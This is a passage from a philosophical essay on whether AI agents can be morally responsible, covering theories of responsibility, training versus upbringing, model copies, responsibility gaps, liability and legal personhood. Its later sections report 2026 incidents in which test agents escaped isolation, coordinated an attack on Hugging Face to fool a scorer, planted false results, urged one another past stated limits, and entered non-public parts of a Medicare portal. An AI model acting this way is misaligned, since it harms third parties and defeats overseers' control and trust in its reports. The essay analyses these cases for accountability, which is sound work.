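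Historical theories say that responsibility also depends on how the agent came to be the way it is. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that leading historical theorists don't apply this idea to designed agents the way Hakli and Mäkelä do. Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1 but not in Case 2, because he thinks a mind that scientists programmed from the start can still be Plum's own. Mele says that anyone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism should regard Ernie as free and responsible.

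Mele's own condition is also narrower than the one Hakli and Mäkelä draw from his work. In *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025), he excuses agents who were responsible for their long-standing values but have just had them replaced, without their consent, by radically different ones. A newly made agent has no such past. Mele imagines Athena, who is created by magic as an adult with beliefs and values already in place but can shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he thinks she might be responsible for the first thing she does. This suggests that whether an AI system can give up its values matters more than whether somebody installed them.

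### If nobody made themselves

In 1994 Galen Strawson (the son of P. F. Strawson, who wrote about resentment) gave an argument that would excuse every AI system at once. In outline:

1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least mentally.
3. For that, they must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of values they already had.
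4. They must then be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, and for the values behind them, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

The argument doesn't assume determinism, because if chance had formed part of someone's character, she wouldn't have chosen that part either. A language model didn't choose its training, but the conclusion applies equally to the model's developers and everyone else. Strawson uses "ultimate" responsibility to mean a kind that could make it just to send people to heaven or hell. Many philosophers reply that people can deserve blame, or owe an explanation, without being responsible in that sense. If that reply works for humans, the same argument can't be a reason to excuse machines.

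Critics of AI responsibility therefore face a dilemma. If they say that no agent is responsible when its values come from outside it, they excuse humans as well as machines. If they say only that an agent isn't responsible when somebody has overridden its earlier values, they don't excuse ordinary humans, but they don't excuse a newly trained model either, because it had no settled values to override. They need a principle between these two that rests on some difference between training a model and bringing up a child.

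### Upbringing and training

Developers use several methods to train values into models. In "constitutional AI", which Anthropic published in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and its choices guide reinforcement learning. In 2024 OpenAI described a related method, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

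Four differences from upbringing might matter, and the two kinds of theory treat them differently:

| Proposed difference | Structural theories | Historical theories |
|---|---|---|
| Developers aim at particular values, and with more precision than parents | Irrelevant, if the agent now has the right make-up | Some count the designer's intention, others don't |
| People get the chance to revise their values | Only the present ability to revise them can matter | Some also require that the agent has had a part in forming them |
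| Training bypasses reason | Irrelevant once the values are in place | Very important if it replaced earlier values |
| Other people can easily change a model's values later | Relevant if the values are too unstable to belong to the agent | Relevant once somebody has actually changed them |

Parents also aim at particular values, and some plan their children's characters in detail, so the difference in intention must be mostly one of precision. Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do. Developers know much less about what their models will do. The models tend to avoid unwelcome questions, for example, which presumably nobody intended. Robyn Repko Waller proposed in 2014 that people deserve less blame or praise for an action if someone else intended them to do it and brought it about. Oddly, this would reduce the accounting agent's credit for protecting the court papers, which its developers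 wanted, but not its blame for deleting the invoices, which nobody wanted.

Gudmunsen avoids this result by dropping intention. He builds on a proposal by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who look for the "causal source" of an action, the factor whose changes go most reliably with changes in the action. When you travel home, the source is normally your decision, since you would have stayed if you had decided to. If a kidnapper were going to take you home whatever you decided, the source would be the kidnapper. Gudmunsen holds that an action isn't autonomous if its causal source is something another agent did. He thinks that most human actions pass this test, because upbringing is the source of only some of them, but that every current AI system fails it. He suggests evolving artificial agents, so that the source of their actions would be evolutionary forces rather than a designer.

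Gudmunsen seems too confident about present systems. Whether the accounting agent deletes a file might depend more reliably on how valuable it takes the file to be than on any decision its developers made, and experiments could look into this. His principle also has a strange result in a variant of Beth's story where an electrical field happens to change her values exactly as the brainwashers did. He accepts that this Beth meets his condition because no agent was involved, even though she had no more say in the change than the original Beth.

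The chance to revise one's values is a more promising difference. Hakli and Mäkelä describe the son of a tyrannical soldier who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell this story about a robot. A language model can reconsider a view during a conversation, but it normally loses the change when the conversation ends unless it keeps notes, and it doesn't control its own retraining. Constitutional AI uses a model's own criticisms to shape its values, but the company writes the principles, and the model can't decline to take part.

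Young children have had little chance to revise their values either. Mele considers Mickey, a nice little boy whose kindness to a playmate may be the first thing he has ever been responsible for. Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, argues that a child's first values are dumb luck however he came by them, so their origin can't matter at this stage. Mele disagrees. He thinks that if manipulators gave Mickey a nasty child's values overnight, it would be unfair to blame him for being unkind the next morning, partly because Mickey had already shaped his old values a little by learning from what he did. Mele also suggests that an agent with no responsibility for its own make-up might not be fully responsible for what it does. For AI systems, this would be a better argument for reduced responsibility than for no responsibility.

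Parents praise, scold and set an example long before a child can weigh a reason, so early upbringing doesn't fit the contrast people often draw between parents, who give reasons, and training, which just changes the network. Mele says that a devil who builds values into a new agent doesn't bypass its capacity to control its own mind, because it has no such capacity yet. The same may be true of the first rounds of training. Retraining a model that already has settled values, and can defend them, looks more like what the dean did to Beth. So the same technique could be a kind of upbringing early in training and manipulation once the model has settled values.

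Bypassing a person's reason doesn't necessarily excuse everything they do afterwards. In an example from Mele, Phil is a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly change this belief overnight, and the next morning he goes to help build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit for this, presumably because he was already kind before the surgery.

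The fact that other people can easily change a model's values doesn't by itself excuse the model. Someone who could be brainwashed tomorrow is still responsible for what she does today. We should worry more that a developer can change a model's values fairly easily while the model itself has hardly any lasting control over them. Adults can partly change their own values, and other people usually find those values hard to change.

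### What the developers' documents ask for

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) comes close to a structural theory. It says that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that Anthropic hopes Claude's actions will coherently express values that Claude endorses. It asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, as a mature adult would. It also calls Anthropic ultimately responsible for Claude, and for now it gives human oversight priority over Claude's other values. Anthropic concedes that Claude's agreement with the document is weak evidence that the document is right, because training on it helped produce that agreement. For the same reason, Claude's endorsement of its values is weak evidence that they are its own.

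The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to Popa's picture. It ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI above the developers who build on its models and developers above users. The model isn't supposed to have final goals of its own. It may pursue only goals that follow from those instructions and from the Spec, and it may not treat its own survival as an end or appoint itself an enforcer of morality. It still has to use judgment, for instance about what a user meant.

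Both documents state what a company wants, which training may not produce. For example, a model trained to have no goals of its own might acquire some, and a model trained to take responsibility for its mistakes might learn only to write good apologies.

### One model, thousands of copies

If an AI system is responsible for the lost invoices, we also have to say what counts as the system. The developer has one trained network, the model, but customers may be running thousands of copies of it at once, each with its own instructions and record of what it has done. Suppose 1,000 copies carried out similar transfers under the same pressure, and 30 of them deleted files. All the copies share the model's tendency to delete, but 970 of them deleted nothing. We don't blame a man for an assault by his identical twin, even if both have the same temper. The comparison is weaker if the 30 differed from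 the rest only in the random draw of words, since such a draw isn't a choice.

Mele imagines a case that resembles a short run of a language model. Adult human bodies that have never been conscious each receive a copy of an actual person's entire psychology, so their memories are false. Each lives for at most a minute and must make a serious moral decision in that time. Mele believes the copy and the original are different persons, and he declines to say whether the copy is responsible for its decision. The case for responsibility is in some ways weaker for a language model's run, since there is no original who lived through anything.

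The answer may depend on the kind of responsibility. Attributability fits the model best, because a character seen across thousands of runs shows what the system is like better than any single run does. Answerability fits the run that deleted the invoices, or a series of runs that share notes, because the agent's reasons are recorded there. Accountability requires something that lasts long enough to make repairs. A later run could rebuild the invoices from bank statements, much as a company's new directors pay debts that the old ones ran up. But the law defines what counts as the same company, and there is no such settled rule for models.

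Retraining makes the problem harder. A small update that corrects how a model writes dates hardly creates a new agent. If an update reversed the model's values, we would have reason to treat it as a different agent, or as the same agent after something like Beth's brainwashing. People who reform stay answerable for their past partly because they remember it and helped to change themselves, but a retrained model may not remember its past or have had any part in the change.

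Instructions can change a model's apparent character within seconds, as the experiments with assigned roles showed. Suppose a lender tells a model to act as a ruthless debt collector. Unlike a murder on stage, the model's threats would be real and sent to real people. Researchers could give the model many such roles and see what stays the same. If it refused in every role to threaten a debtor who had mentioned suicide, we would have some reason to call it a single agent with limits of its own. If its limits changed with each role, it would make more sense to treat the model together with its instructions as the agent, and the lender would have written part of that agent's character.

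## Who should answer when an AI agent causes harm?

The client who lost her invoices wants somebody to explain the loss and repair it, whether or not anyone can say which copy of the agent counts as the offender. With an ordinary machine, we usually know whom to ask. If a car crashes because the factory fitted its brakes badly, the manufacturer answers, and if the car was working properly, the driver does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this breaks down for machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

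1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can do this for a machine that learns its own rules for acting.
3. So its makers and users aren't responsible for what it does by those rules.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So some harms have nobody who is responsible for them.

Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". He thought societies would have to face it because giving up such machines was unrealistic. The three-step argument would close the gap by making an intelligent machine responsible for its own actions. Most of Matthias's critics argue instead that the makers are still responsible. Both sides can draw on two incidents from 2026.

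### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on very hard hacking puzzles. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

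Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence only on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly a day later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

According to METR, the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An earlier report in Fortune (2026), from late July, had described them as looking for the solutions to their puzzles. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving anything, but they thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident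 and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have raised any agent's score. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the puzzles that came up on the message board.

This account of the agents' motives is provisional. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of activity, and had AI agents do much of the reading, though it says they were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

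Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that it wouldn't sue for now. In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI demanding answers, and on 30 September an AI safety group sued OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes the lawsuit's central claim, "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and reports OpenAI's reply that the suit has no merit.

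California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, and that no court had yet tested the allegations. OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

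### The Medicare portal

In the other incident, in June, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much public money was spent on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it took steps that nobody had authorised. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that it entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, read internal files and saved some files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no sign that the model opened anyone's medical records. Going by the public accounts, the agent was simply trying to finish the task.

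OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while looking through its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The government set up a taskforce to investigate. It was also reviewing whether the breach had broken Australian law and considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

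By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the cost of searching OpenAI's records for other incidents at more than US$500,000 a day. As of late November, nobody seems to have paid compensation in either case.

Matthias's gap doesn't arise for one part of this, the weeks of silence between August and September, because people, not a learning machine, decided to wait. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone, and he apologised for that decision.

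### Did OpenAI have to predict the attack?

Matthias's first claim is too strict if it means that people must predict exactly what a machine will do to be responsible for the harm it causes. Someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest is to blame if the fire spreads, even if she couldn't predict which trees would burn. On this view, to be responsible, OpenAI needed only to foresee that agents trained to break into computers might escape their test.

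There is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. By its account, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't grasp how much this mattered. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) quotes California's lawsuit, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its team did notice these signs at the time, although warning signs look clearer afterwards.

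So the gap in this case is narrow, if there is one. OpenAI probably couldn't have guessed that 700 agents would attack another company over a check that didn't exist, but it could have guessed that some of them would get out. The gap should also shrink with experience. The law professor Ryan Calo says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that proving such an incident foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

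An unforeseeable harm would still leave a responsibility gap, and some philosophers fill it by separating the duty to answer for a harm from fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends "strict moral answerability", the view that whoever puts an agent to work owes others an explanation of what it does, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions.

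Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she checked each one, there would be no point in having the agent. But she can set rules beforehand, say when the agent must ask her, and later read its records and improve the rules. Suppose it sends a journalist a colleague's unpublished results because of a rule everyone had thought safe. She owes the colleague an answer, even though she would never have sent the email herself.

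This gives the colleague someone to ask but perhaps nobody to blame. In 2016, John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" and worried that people would look for a scapegoat. I doubt that we always need someone to blame, because people who lose a house to lightning want help and manage without a culprit.

### The three steps applied to the attack

The Hugging Face attack is also a good test of the three-step argument, because the agents left so much written reasoning. The premise that they were intelligent holds on List's definition, because they divided up work, discovered previously unknown security flaws and built on each other's results.

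The step to choice holds fairly well too. It is hard to explain why hundreds of agents that already had the answers attacked a company that couldn't help them, unless we mention what they wanted and what they wrongly believed about the scorer. They also seem to have had alternatives. At least one agent that came across the attack judged it malicious and kept away. (The 500 or so agents on the message board that never joined are weaker evidence, since some may have stopped running before the attack began.)

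A proper test of causal control is missing. Researchers could run the same puzzles in a sealed copy of the test and tell half the agents that the scorer looks only at the answer. If those agents handed in their answers and stopped, their belief about the scorer would have changed what they did. But OpenAI has quarantined the model behind most of the attack, so outsiders can't easily run this test.

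The evidence is not enough to show that AI agents are responsible for what they do. One agent wrote that what the group was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but then put the goal first. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. A different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the notes seem to show receptivity to reasons, and the pause suggests some reactivity. But we don't know whether those reasons were moral. A new employee may know that a cupboard is off limits without knowing whom she would hurt by opening it. In their notes, the agents wrote mostly about scope and permission, and little about the people at Hugging Face who would have to clean up. Their stated reasons may also not be their real ones. It would help to know whether the agents would have held back more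 from a hospital than from a software company.

The step to values has the least support. Some agents gave up their own attempt at a puzzle to collect information for the rest, which looks like a sacrifice for the group. But METR notes that agents sometimes took such risks because they thought they had little to lose, having already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to see. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar cheating. An agent that keeps chasing a score when the puzzle can't be solved, and never asks whether the score is worth having, seems to have a target rather than a value. The agent that kept away is a better candidate for having a value, but we can't tell from one refusal whether it would refuse again.

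### People and companies alone

In practice, everyone has treated both incidents as OpenAI's responsibility. The lawsuits name the company, and its officer apologised. The Vatican defends this approach in principle. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note from two of its departments, says that between humans and machines, only humans are truly moral agents, because they act freely and accept the consequences. It places ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI on the people who make them, and calls for someone to be accountable at every stage. A message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV to a UN conference in July 2025 said that responsibility begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and that users share in it.

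The note's reasons for the policy rest partly on a religious account of the human person. Someone who doesn't accept that account can still adopt the policy if they think that present AI systems don't meet the conditions for responsibility.

The main difficulty is that the victim may have to prove that a human was at fault. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares the agents with a human employee. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise at work, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed him carefully. American law doesn't recognise AI systems as employees or as persons with duties, so this rule doesn't apply to them. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was negligent, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A company can therefore benefit from the law not treating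 its AI system as a wrongdoer.

Weil's remedy is strict liability, the rule for people who keep wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger pays for the damage however good the cage was. This keeps responsibility with people and spares the victim from having to prove negligence, the hardest part of the case. One worry is that developers would pay for harms they could not have prevented, which might discourage useful work as well as dangerous work. Another is that the wrong people may be blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish has described how the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they barely controlled. In a company, the blame could easily fall on the engineer on duty and not the executives who set the schedule.

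### Sharing it out

Many people contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Some at OpenAI decided to run the models with weaker safeguards, and others noticed the first signs but didn't get the warning to the right place. The test's designers had unintentionally included unsolvable puzzles. If the agents were responsible to some degree, they would share responsibility with these people.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. Roughly, people may set the wrong limits, the limits may not reach the agent in a form it can use, the agent may not keep to them, or nobody may properly review what it did. Different people are responsible for each kind. In the July case, the late-May observation falls under the last kind and the unsolvable puzzles fall under the first.

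The danger is that everyone blames someone else. Even at the Australian hearing, Kwon suggested that the country's organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible advice, but it can sound like shifting blame when it comes from the company whose agent got in.

Responsibility needn't shrink when more people have it, though. If two men push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is to blame for the whole loss. The problem arises when compensation is divided by share of responsibility. Suppose a court values a client's loss at $1 million and assigns 30% of the responsibility to an AI agent, which owns nothing. If everyone pays only their own share, the client loses $300,000, and the agent's makers save money by blaming it. A court can prevent this by making the human defendants liable for the full amount, whether or not it considers the agent responsible.

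### Answerable but not blameworthy

On a more modest view, an AI agent could have a duty to explain its actions to us without being an appropriate target for blame or punishment. Its developer or user would pay for the harm. People would still question the agent, correct it and take its answers seriously, which is the most useful part of talking to it. This view is compatible with thinking that only beings that can suffer can be blamed.

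The July investigation gives some idea of how it would work. METR's team learned why agents joined the attack by reading what they had written to themselves at the time, which is probably better evidence than an apology produced afterwards. But reading those notes isn't the same as asking the agents to justify themselves. The agents also had a reason to falsify the record. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 7% of the transcripts contained false results that agents had deliberately planted. The agents seemed to want to deceive the scorer, but seldom humans. The planted results were small tests that were easy to spot, and an agent that cheated more carefully would be harder to question.

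Calling an AI system answerable but not morally responsible also raises a philosophical problem. It requires siding with Shoemaker against Smith, who holds that a system that is answerable is already morally responsible.

### Personhood as a legal tool

Legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, and companies are the familiar case. No country seems to have given this general status to an AI system, and several lawmakers have ruled it out:

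| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | European Union | Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for damage |
| October 2020 | European Union | Parliament decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality |
| 2022 | Idaho | A new law barred personhood for AI |
| 2023 | North Dakota | Lawmakers excluded AI from the legal definition of a person |
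| December 2023 | United Kingdom | The Supreme Court held that an AI system can't be the inventor named in a patent |
| 2024 | Utah | A new law stopped public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person |

Other rules deal with companies that blame their software. After its website's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about fares, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that make producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof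 of fault. Only individuals can claim under those rules, so Hugging Face couldn't have used them.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, granting some and withholding others. It argues against starting with the question of whether an AI system really is a person. Courts have long allowed people to sue a ship. If the owner is abroad or hides behind other companies, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship did wrong. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor, so its bundle is mostly about what people owe to the river.

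An AI agent could need something like the ship's bundle. If an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and then ruins someone, a court that could treat it as a defendant could take its money and shut it down. An alternative is to require every agent to have a registered human sponsor, but the paper replies that sponsors die too, and that people can hide behind anonymous companies. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, likewise thinks that company liability doesn't cover agents with no owner.

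The main worry is that companies that are easy to sue would also use legal personhood for agents to avoid liability. A firm could assign its riskiest work to an agent that is a legal person with almost no money, then tell victims to sue the agent. Unlike a ship, which has value and can be in only one harbour, an agent may own nothing and have copies on other servers. Lawmakers could require insurance and keep known owners fully liable, reserving personhood for agents with no known owner. OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own in both of the 2026 incidents, so personhood would have added nothing in either case.

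### Work that agents shouldn't do

Some philosophers would rather keep certain questions of responsibility from arising. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues for a ban on machines that select and kill people without a human operator, and his case has two halves:

- If the machines lack capacities very like ours, they can't make moral judgments or answer for the deaths, so they mustn't decide whom to kill.
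- If they have such capacities, they understand value much as we do, and it would be cruel to create them only to kill and be killed.

The second half of Zárdai's argument assumes that a machine with all the other capacities for responsibility would also be conscious. Someone who agrees with Semler that moral agency doesn't require feeling can reject this assumption but might still object to making a moral agent for a single violent purpose. A simpler objection to the first half is that a missile can't answer for deaths either, yet we hold the officer who fires it responsible. Zárdai would have to reply that an officer who releases an autonomous weapon no longer decides who dies, which is true of only some such weapons. There is also a practical worry that governments that obeyed a ban would face enemies that didn't.

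The first half of the argument also applies outside war. It suggests that we should be reluctant to leave a decision to an agent when a mistake can't be undone and no person can answer for it. That doesn't rule out most office work. The accounting firm can let its agent copy a client's files and have one of its own staff decide whether to delete the originals.
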